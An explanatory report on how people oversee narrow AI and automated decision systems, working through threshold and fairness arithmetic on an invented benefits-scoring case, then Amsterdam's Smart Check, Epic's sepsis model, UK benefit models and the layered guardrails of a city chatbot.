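# Human oversight of narrow AI: guardrails, journalism, regulation and decommissioning

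## What narrow AI, oversight and accountability mean

Narrow AI is software that an organisation builds and deploys for one specific task, such as scoring benefit claims or answering residents' questions about city rules. People control it mainly by adjusting what it may do, exposing its faults publicly, regulating its owners, and taking it out of use.

An invented case shows how these differ. A benefits office pays housing support to 100,000 households. It buys a program that gives every claim a risk score from 0 to 100, which should rise with the chance that the office is paying too much. If a claim scores 70 or above, the program suspends the payment and sends a letter that asks for six months of payslips but doesn't mention the score. One letter goes to a hospital cleaner whose rent is due on Friday. Her hours change from week to week, and she has reported every change. The program treats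 fluctuations in reported income as a warning sign, so her careful reporting raised her score.

The office could fix this itself by raising the cut-off, dropping income variation from the calculation, or adding a guardrail (an adjustable limit on what a system may take in, put out or trigger) so that no payment stops until a caseworker has looked at the file. If the office does nothing, a local reporter could collect letters from the cleaner and forty others, notice how many work shifts, and publish the story. A tribunal could order the office to pay the cleaner's arrears, and a regulator could demand the vendor's documentation and fine the office. The office could also switch the program off, go back to random checks and reopen the suspended claims. One response often leads to another, as when an article prompts an inquiry that ends the contract. Each requires a different person to have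 the relevant information and the power to act on it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The number of people in the cleaner's position depends partly on the threshold, which is the score at which the program acts (here 70), and on the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the property the program looks for. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 households receive too much, a base rate of 2 per cent. Suppose also that the program catches 80 per cent of the overpayments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the households whose payments are correct.

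| | Payment too high | Payment correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 70 or more | 1,600 | 4,900 (false positives) | 6,500 |
| Score below 70 | 400 (false negatives) | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is one that it wrongly misses. Of the 6,500 letters, 1,600 go to households with a real overpayment. That is about a quarter. The other three quarters go to people like the cleaner, because 5 per cent of a very large group is more people than 80 per cent of a small one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the system catches and *f* the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags, then

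share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

which comes to 0.016 / 0.065, or roughly 25 per cent, for the benefits office. Install the identical program where one household in ten receives too much and the figure rises to 64 per cent. So nobody can judge a tool of this kind from its error rates alone, without knowing the population it runs on. Overall accuracy helps even less. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the program classifies 94.7 per cent of claims correctly, and a program that flagged nobody at all would reach 98.

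Now suppose the office moves the threshold to 85, and that at this setting the program catches half of the overpayments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the correct claims. Wrong letters fall from 4,900 to 980, but missed overpayments rise from 400 to 1,000. For a given program, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Reducing both takes better information or a better model. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed rent payment is compared with public money that the office may never get back, which is not a technical question.

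### What makes a system narrow

Whether a system is narrow depends on what its provider designed it to do and what its deployer does with it. The provider is the firm or agency that builds or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on the public, on patients or on staff. In the invented case, the vendor is the provider and the office is the deployer. The boundary around the task matters because a bounded task usually has known inputs, a short list of possible outputs and some fact against which a person can check the result, such as whether the household received too much.

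A general-purpose model has no such boundary. The large language models behind today's chatbots can draft a letter, translate it and write computer code, and nobody can specify in advance what a correct output would be across all those uses. But whether a system is narrow depends more on how it is deployed than on the underlying technology. A city that restricts a language model to questions about refuse collection has deployed a narrow system, even though the model could do much more.

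Older public-sector tools mostly fit the narrow pattern. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) describes them as software that flagged risks, summarised files or ranked options for an official who visibly made the decision. AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, fit the pattern badly because, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the usual models of oversight were developed for systems with identifiable points at which a human can step in.

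Much of the evidence about controlling narrow systems comes from software that uses no machine learning and applies rules people wrote, such as an Australian tool for assessing older people's care needs. On a strict definition, this software is arguably not AI. The wider term "automated decision system" covers any software that makes or shapes decisions about people, whether it was learned from data or written as rules. This report includes rule-based systems partly because the process is the same for the person affected, since data about her goes in, a number or category comes out, and an organisation acts on it. They also provide useful evidence because a written rule is easier to control than a learned model, as anyone who obtains the document can read why it produced a given result. If officials could not keep a written rule in check, there is little reason to expect them to do better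 with a statistical model whose workings they cannot read. For the same reason, success with a written rule is weaker evidence about learned models.

### Control, oversight and accountability

People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion about AI policy follows.

Control is the ability to change what a system does. An engineer at the vendor who can change the threshold has control, even if she never looks at a claim.

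Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system "for a specific task". Their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system and its outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job, train the person who does it and give that person a place in the organisation. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

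The framework separates at least three layers of oversight, and the benefits office example shows why one is rarely enough. In real-time oversight, a caseworker reads each flag and can cancel it before the payment stops. In systemic oversight, an analyst studies a month of flags together and may have the model redesigned or retrained. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces the law and the contract. The caseworker who opens the cleaner's file sees an irregular income and a high score, so the flag looks reasonable. The analyst notices that the program keeps flagging shift workers by comparing hundreds of files.

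A person can also be assigned to oversee a system without being able to control it. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can intervene only if she both understands that something is wrong and has the means to change it. An organisation that gives a reviewer the responsibility for preventing harm but not the power to do so creates what they call an illusion of control. A caseworker with ninety seconds per file and no authority to restart a payment is in that position. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from the empirical record on human reviewers that the default assumption should be that human oversight does not work, and that an agency proposing to rely on it should have to produce evidence that it improves outcomes. This leaves open the possibility that some arrangements will meet that burden of proof.

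Scholars of government most often start from the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* in 2007, while studying the European Union. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required. If the office publishes the program's source code on its website, it has been transparent, but under this definition it has not yet given an account to anyone, because no particular body has questioned it. The consequences need only be possible, and for Bovens that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information.

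He also explains that control is broader than accountability, because a ministry can control the office through budgets, orders and regulations, most of which take effect before the office acts and don't require it to explain itself. Accountability concerns conduct that has already happened, though an official who expects hard questions later may behave differently now.

The program cannot be the actor because, as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) puts it, algorithms are neither moral nor legal agents. The organisations that design and deploy them can answer for what happens, but it is less clear which organisation should, or who inside it. The vendor trained the model, the ministry set a savings target, a committee picked the number 70, and a caseworker's name is at the foot of the letter. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Bovens lists four ways for a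 forum to deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member responsible for the whole, or weigh each individual's contribution. Courts and administrative bodies often choose the organisation, because then they don't have to work out which official did what. That is probably the quickest way for the cleaner to get her money, but it may never reveal why the committee chose 70.

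Forums differ in their powers. A court can order a remedy. Many ombudsmen have no formal power to impose sanctions, though Bovens observes that they can still be very effective in getting redress. The consequences of facing a journalist are informal, such as an official having to explain himself in front of television cameras. But the definition requires that the actor be obliged to come forward, and a press office can usually decline to comment. A newspaper on its own is therefore often only part of a forum, and its strength depends on whether a body with legal powers takes up the story.

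It also matters who set the forum up and who pays for it. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post, and remains the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The Board's rulings on individual cases are binding, and Meta restored an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities after the Board overturned its removal. The Board's wider recommendations are not binding. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a 2026 opinion piece, proposes the Board as a model for AI companies, with changes to how it is funded and how much weight its findings carry. A founding member of the Board wrote the piece, so its praise needs some discounting, and its admissions of the Board's limits are more credible.

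### Police patrols and fire alarms

A forum can find out in two ways that there is something to ask about. The standard distinction between them comes from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), whose *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* is about how the United States Congress oversees federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators go looking for misconduct, as officers do when they drive around a district. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait until the people affected complain.

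In a later article, *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins explained that politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. Waiting for a complaint takes little of their time. A complaint also shows that somebody cares about the problem, so fixing it wins credit with voters, whereas a patrol may find problems that no constituent cares about. He also thought alarms were better at securing compliance. The preference has limits, since Congress still does a great deal of routine oversight without a complaint.

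In the case of software, a regulator is on patrol when it checks a random sample of the office's claims every year, and its complaints line is a fire alarm. Journalists mostly work on the alarm side, carrying complaints from people with no power to people who have some. A newsroom that obtains the program and runs invented claims through it is doing something closer to a patrol, though it has no right to inspect the office.

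People can raise an alarm only if procedures are already in place that let them learn of a problem. McCubbins shows how American administrative procedure law provides these for federal agencies. Agencies must announce in advance what they are considering, take comments, respond to the evidence and keep a public record, which lets interested groups learn enough to call in Congress. The cleaner has nothing comparable. Her letter doesn't mention a score, so she may well think a lost payslip caused the whole problem.

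People who raise the alarm have interests of their own. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call them sentinels and review what game theorists have found about them. One result, from the economist Canice Prendergast, closely fits a benefits office. Clients complain when an official refuses them something and keep quiet when he grants it, whether or not the decision was right. In the table above, 4,900 households have reason to complain about a wrong flag, but the 400 whose overpayments the program missed will keep quiet. An office that relies only on complaints will therefore hear about wrong flags and not about missed overpayments. Regular checks on a random sample are the obvious way to find the errors that nobody reports.

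A related model of judges who dissent to attract a higher court's attention shows that those who raise the alarm too often are eventually ignored. In their own analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that voters can learn a great deal from alarms raised by an incumbent's challengers, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent simply calls the alarms fake. Cameron and Gordon therefore emphasize trusted media and investigative reporting. The analogy between elections and software seems fair. An office can easily dismiss the charge that its program is unfair to shift workers until someone produces the claims, the scores and a comparison group.

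### Collingridge's dilemma

All of this takes time, and delay has its own drawbacks. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of his work, quotes his account of it. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reproduces his best-known version, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

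The benefits office can most easily return to its old manual process in the first month. The process still exists and the staff who ran it are still at their desks, so going back would take an afternoon. But no appeal has reached a tribunal yet, and no one has enough cases to see a pattern. Four years later the pattern is obvious, but the investigators have left, the budget assumes the savings, two other departments use the scores, and thousands of past decisions were based on them.

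Collingridge recommended keeping technologies corrigible, meaning that people continually search for errors and choose paths on which they can still correct them. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He also advised keeping other options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment, the process by which other things come to depend on a technology that people may want to change. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few large, specialised ones. For the office, this advice would mean keeping a few investigators in practice, writing an exit clause into the contract, and having the program send a query instead of stopping a payment.

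### The claim that narrow systems stay controllable

Narrow AI seems to have an advantage here, because one program doing one job in one office looks like the small, replaceable unit that Collingridge favoured. This leads to a hopeful and fairly common view that a system built for a bounded task stays controllable, because people can see its errors, correct them, make somebody answer for them and eventually stop using it. The view rests on four premises and needs all of them. They are only partly about software, and also concern budgets, contracts, legal powers and what outsiders manage to find out.

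1. People can recognise errors in a bounded task, because there is a right answer to compare the output with. The doubt is that many bad outcomes arise while a system is working exactly as its designers intended, as Santoro stresses, and then there is no malfunction to find.
2. People can correct the behaviour without causing comparable harm elsewhere. Yet moving the threshold from 70 to 85 spared 3,920 households a wrong letter and let 600 more overpayments through, so a correction may only shift the harm onto someone else.
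3. Outsiders can learn of a fault and compel an answer. But a claimant who does not know that a score exists cannot challenge it, and a reporter who does know cannot force the office to reply.
4. The deployer, or someone with authority over it, can remove the system at a tolerable cost. An office that has let its investigators go may find that it has nothing to put in the program's place.

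## Adjusting systems that score and classify people

The threshold is the easiest part of the benefits office's program to change, because it is a single number. The office and its vendor could also change what information the model uses, which past cases it learns from, what outcome it predicts, which households it never scores, and what happens after a high score. Each change needs someone with the authority to make it and some facts about the current errors, or nobody will be able to tell whether it helped.

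| Part of the system | A possible change | Who can usually make it | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Drop month-to-month income variation | The vendor's engineers | How much accuracy falls, and whether other inputs stand in for the missing one |
| Training data and weights | Add claims picked at random, or make some past cases count for more | Whoever trains the model | How the training cases differ from the claims now arriving |
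| Target variable (the outcome the model predicts) | Predict large overpayments instead of any overpayment | The office's managers, with the vendor | How often two caseworkers agree on the label |
| Threshold | Flag at 85 instead of 70 | The office | Both kinds of error at each setting, for each group |
| Exclusions | Never score a household that faces eviction | The office or its ministry | How many claims drop out, and what errors they contain |
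| What a flag triggers | Send a query and keep paying | The office, within the law | How long payments stop, and how many flags staff can check |

These measurements are harder to get than a table suggests. Staff find false positives during their ordinary work, when they open flagged files and see nothing wrong. To find false negatives, they have to randomly check files that the program passed, which takes up time the office bought the program to save.

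A badly chosen target variable is particularly easy to miss, and moving the threshold won't fix it. Models that predict health outcomes often rely on spending or treatment records because those records are available. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues point out in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) that such records reflect unequal access to care, so a model built on them tends to overlook people who never got treatment.

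How much harm a wrong flag does depends on what the flag triggers. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a tool that scans claimants' letters for signs of vulnerability and fast-tracks the people it finds. A person flagged wrongly by that tool gets help sooner than necessary, whereas a wrong flag in the benefits office stops the rent money. Estimates differ even within one field. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites figures for how much more it costs to miss a future reoffender than to raise a false alarm, and they range from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much, so a threshold that suits one end of that range will be badly wrong at the other.

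### Why error rates can't always be equal

Groups often differ in their base rates, and this limits how far anyone can even out the errors between them. Chouldechova expressed the limit as an equation, in a paper that grew out of the dispute over COMPAS, an American score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The equation connects four quantities, each of them measured within one group:

- *p* is the group's base rate.
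- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases, such as overpayments, that the system misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right.

Take a group of *N* people. It contains *pN* true cases, and the system catches *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Since PPV is the share of right flags and 1 − PPV the share of wrong ones, each right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. To get the false positive rate, divide that by the number of sound cases, (1 − *p*)*N*. The *N* cancels, which leaves

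FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the benefits office compares 1,000 households on steady wages, of which 10 per cent are overpaid, with 1,000 households on shift work, of which 20 per cent are overpaid. In both groups, half of the households the program flags have been overpaid, and the program misses 40 per cent of the overpaid households. The last column below shows what happens if the office then requires the false positive rate for shift workers to be as low as the rate for households on steady wages.

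| | Steady wages | Shift work | Shift work at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households paid too much | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Households paid correctly | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Right flags | 60 | 120 | 53 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 120 | 53 |
| PPV | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% | 6.7% |
| Overpayments found | 60% | 60% | 27% |

Shift workers whose payments are correct are more than twice as likely to get a letter as people on steady wages whose payments are correct. Yet flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the program finds the same share of overpayments in each. If the office limits wrong flags to 6.7 per cent of correct claims in both groups, the program can wrongly flag only 53 of the 800 correct shift-work claims. If half of all flags are still right, it will also catch only 53 of the 200 overpayments. Detection falls from 60 per cent to about 27, and missed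 overpayments rise from 80 to 147.

The office could instead let the PPVs differ. If it still found 120 overpayments among shift workers but made only 53 wrong flags, 69 per cent of its flags on them would be right, against 50 per cent for people on steady wages. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be preferable in some cases, because equalizing one kind of error by increasing the other can move the harm to different members of the same group. But the office would need better information about shift workers to do this, because its present program makes 120 wrong flags while finding those 120 overpayments.

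Some fairness goals therefore conflict whenever base rates differ and the system makes mistakes. Some disparities may still be avoidable, because the equation fixes the relationship between the four quantities but not their sizes. If a better model raised the PPV to 80 per cent in both groups and found as many overpayments as before, the false positive rates would fall to 1.7 and 3.8 per cent, and the gap between them would shrink from about 8 percentage points to 2.

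The base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova warns that her data recorded who was caught reoffending, not everyone who reoffended, and that American police solve fewer than half of violent crimes. If the police catch one group's offenders more often, a fairness test on those records can mislead. Similarly, an office whose investigators had always checked shift workers more closely would have found more overpayments among them.

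Someone still has to choose which measure to equalise, and European law may offer little help. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act stresses avoiding discrimination and unfair bias but sets no specific fairness metric.

### Reweighting the training data

Engineers can also try to reduce a disparity earlier, while training the model. Reweighting makes some past cases count for more in training and others for less, without altering any record. In the version Ionescu and colleagues studied, each combination of group and outcome gets a weight equal to the share of the data it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share.

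In the example above, 15 per cent of the 2,000 households are overpaid. If overpayment had nothing to do with the kind of work, overpaid households on steady wages would make up 7.5 per cent of the data. They make up 5 per cent, so each counts as 1.5 cases. Overpaid shift-work households would also make up 7.5 per cent, but they make up 10 per cent, so each counts as 0.75. Correct claims get weights of about 0.94 for steady wages and 1.06 for shift work. After weighting, the overpayment rate is 15 per cent in both groups, and a model trained on this data will link shift work with overpayment less strongly.

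But if the difference between the groups was real, reweighting distorts the data the model learns from. Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect on 3,000 simulated datasets in which every label was accurate. Reweighting brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but partly by making the system miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. The increase was largest when that group was a minority. When it made up a fifth of the data and had a base rate of 13.5 per cent, against 10 per cent for the other group, its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. Roughly three quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this rise.

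Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the same pattern appeared with six kinds of model, so a team that watched only accuracy would have noticed nothing. But when the labels are wrong, reweighting may instead partly correct the error, for example if a minority's cases are missing from the records because doctors screen its members less often. A team needs to know how people produced its labels before it can tell whether reweighting is helping or doing harm.

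### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model for real welfare applicants and then let outsiders study the results. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their joint investigation in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fuller story. Evidence this detailed is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of systems that governments use.

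When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant, or visit the home unannounced. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over this first review. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

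The designers picked an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that is easier to interpret than most. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender and nationality, and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee there checked the flag, another investigated, and a third person in a different department made the decision.

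The training data was a weak point. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any tendency investigators had to suspect some groups more than others. The city admitted that the label the model was built to predict, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

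Lighthouse Reports obtained the original model's results by nationality. Whether the model looks fair, and to whom, depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
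| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants did about 30 per cent worse than Dutch ones on that measure and 70 per cent worse on the false positive rate. Among the people the model flagged, however, a larger share of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly.

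The percentages imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others counted as worth investigating. If the model had the same PPV and miss rate for the non-Dutch group as for the Dutch, Chouldechova's equation would still give the non-Dutch group a false positive rate of about 43 per cent, close to the actual 44. The difference in base rates is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the gap. But those base rates came from investigators' judgements. If investigators were harder on foreign applicants, *p* already includes that bias, and the equation can't separate it from a real difference.

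For its first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

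The team then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the gap grew between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children.

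In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to the journalists, it sent more people to investigation than caseworkers had, and was barely better at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

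Lighthouse Reports attributes the surge in flags to a threshold that was too low, which is consistent with the model being trained on data where half the cases were positive. The city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, since the reweighted model had passed its test before the pilot. Chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications produce few wrong flags in each group. The equation rules out equality on every measure at once, but a poor model can improve on several together, as the benefits office's did when its PPV rose to 80 per cent. Lighthouse therefore overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

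Openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, reports that the pilot's final evaluation found the model apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse, working from the city's own pilot counts, judged the model's performance less favourably. Neither claim is easy to settle because, according to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there are no caseworker results from the same months for comparison.

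Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate, and he later told councillors that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

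The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop the project in March 2022, long before it ended. It argued that running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables in response, and carried on. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that evening out errors by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that this would be hard to detect. He also thought the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk.

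When Amsterdam stopped the model, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept, because going back was also a decision with consequences. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center article. Amsterdam already knew how to test for bias, and a city that drops a model for being biased should at least apply the same test to whatever replaces it.

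### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, rebuilt its faulty sepsis model instead of withdrawing it. The model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on about 38,000 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of admissions but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

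A different threshold would not have fixed Epic's sepsis model. Wong and colleagues also measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance and the minimum of 76 per cent claimed in Epic's documentation. A lower threshold would have caught more patients with sepsis, but it would also have sent nurses to many more patients without it.

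Epic made more fundamental changes to its sepsis model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes affected the target, an input and the training data. The antibiotic orders were a particular problem because doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A model that relies on those orders can look accurate while alerting doctors to something they already know.

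The Michigan figures therefore describe a version that Epic has since replaced, and they shouldn't be held against the current one. But the newer model is harder to judge from outside, because hospitals that train it on their own patients end up with slightly different models, and a good result at one is weaker evidence about another. Each hospital needs to repeat the kind of test Michigan did and include the patients the model failed to flag.

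### The UK's benefit models

The DWP has been less open than Amsterdam. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that the department had released under freedom of information law. It concerned a machine-learning model that flagged suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. The analysis found statistically significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality, but did not cover race or sex. The department defended the model as reasonable and proportionate, arguing in part that a member of staff always made the final decision.

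In late 2026 the department is testing another model, which helps to choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still decide each case. The department credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion in incorrect payments. Its most senior official, Dame Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing equality standards and the department would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected.

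The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the plan, says that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. This figure is the reviews' PPV, and it means that nearly four in five people go through an intrusive review that finds no error. It also gives the trial a benchmark. If a much larger share of the claims that the model selects contain errors, the department could recover the same money with fewer reviews. It would still have to review some claims at random to find out what the model misses and whether the misses and needless reviews fall mainly on particular groups.

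The department says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. This is a reasonable concern, because claimants who knew which answers raised their score could change them. But it doesn't justify withholding the model's error rates by age, disability and nationality. Publishing these would reveal almost nothing useful to fraudsters, and would let outsiders check whether the new model repeats the old one's disparities. Amsterdam handed over the code and documentation for Smart Check while the system was still in development.

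Secrecy also affects the people the model selects. A claimant who doesn't know why the department chose her for review can't point out that its information is out of date. The department could tell her which of her details prompted the review without publishing the whole scoring method, although some details would reveal more of the method than others.

### When people object to the purpose

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, describes repair as the dominant response to algorithmic harm in both research and policy. It adds that repair does little to address objections to a system's existence.

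Some of the objections in Amsterdam were of this kind. Even if Smart Check had flagged only applications with real errors, at equal rates in every group, the Participation Council could still have objected that the city had no business putting every applicant's data through a risk model to find a small number of frauds. De Zwart asked whether it was legitimate at all to judge citizens by predictions from past behaviour. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, and other advocates wanted the city to address what they saw as the real problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and officials who treat claimants with distrust.

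The city argued that its caseworkers already checked every application for irregularities and sent many people to investigators for no good reason, so a more accurate model would have spared some applicants an unpleasant experience. That is a fair reply to concerns about wrong flags, but it doesn't address the complaint that the city was looking for the wrong thing. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to social assistance but have never applied for it.

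A data team can't settle which of those systems a city should have. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said that questions such as how the city regards profiling are political or ethical and don't fit in a checkbox. She and her fellow councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot, after the city had worked on it for years.

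## Setting limits on chatbots that do one job

A scoring program returns a number, so its owner can list its possible outputs in advance. A chatbot that answers questions about city rules also has only one job, but it can reply with any sentence, and no single cut-off separates good replies from bad ones. Its owner therefore has to set several limits at different points between the question and the answer.

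### From the question to the answer

Suppose a restaurant owner in New York asks a city chatbot whether she may keep part of her waiters' tips. The correct answer is no. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

The city has given the model standing instructions, which the software places before every question. The instructions might be to answer only questions about city government, use only the documents supplied, and say when those documents don't contain the answer. Instructions are easy to change and influence most replies. But the model processes them as text, like the question itself, and nothing in the software guarantees that it will follow them, so it can give inaccurate answers even when instructed to be accurate.

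An input filter checks the question before the model receives it. The filter may be a list of banned words, or a smaller model that scores the question for things like abuse or irrelevance and blocks it if the score is too high. It can stop a request for a racist joke. It will rightly let the question about tips through, because the question is harmless and the danger is in the answer, which the model hasn't written yet.

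The next step is retrieval. The system searches a set of approved documents, such as the city's own web pages, for passages close in meaning to the question, and adds the best few to what the model reads. These passages are a better source than what the model learned from the internet, and the city can correct an answer by editing a page. Retrieval fails if the right page is missing or out of date, or if the search picks the wrong one. For example, the search might find a page explaining when restaurants can count tips towards the minimum wage, which could lead the model to a wrong "yes" even if the page is correct.

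The model then writes its answer, and an output filter checks it. Many output filters look for text that would be objectionable in any setting, such as insults or sexual content. A reply that the owner may keep some of the tips is polite and on topic, so it passes. A stricter filter compares the answer with the retrieved passages and blocks any claim they don't support. This can catch an invented rule, but not an error in the passages themselves. Another model often makes the comparison, and it also makes mistakes.

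The owner sees a disclaimer next to the answer, advising her to check it. The disclaimer doesn't catch errors, and to follow it she has to look up the rule herself, which is the work she was hoping to avoid. The last layer is a handover to a member of staff. This helps when the user or the software can tell that something has gone wrong, for example after a refusal or a mention of self-harm, but a fluent wrong answer gives neither of them a sign that help is needed.

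A city can avoid much of this by not letting a model write the answers. Los Angeles closely curated its chatbots' content and didn't use large language models, its chief information officer told Offenhartz (2024) in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses*. Such a bot can only repeat what somebody wrote, so it can't answer questions that nobody foresaw.

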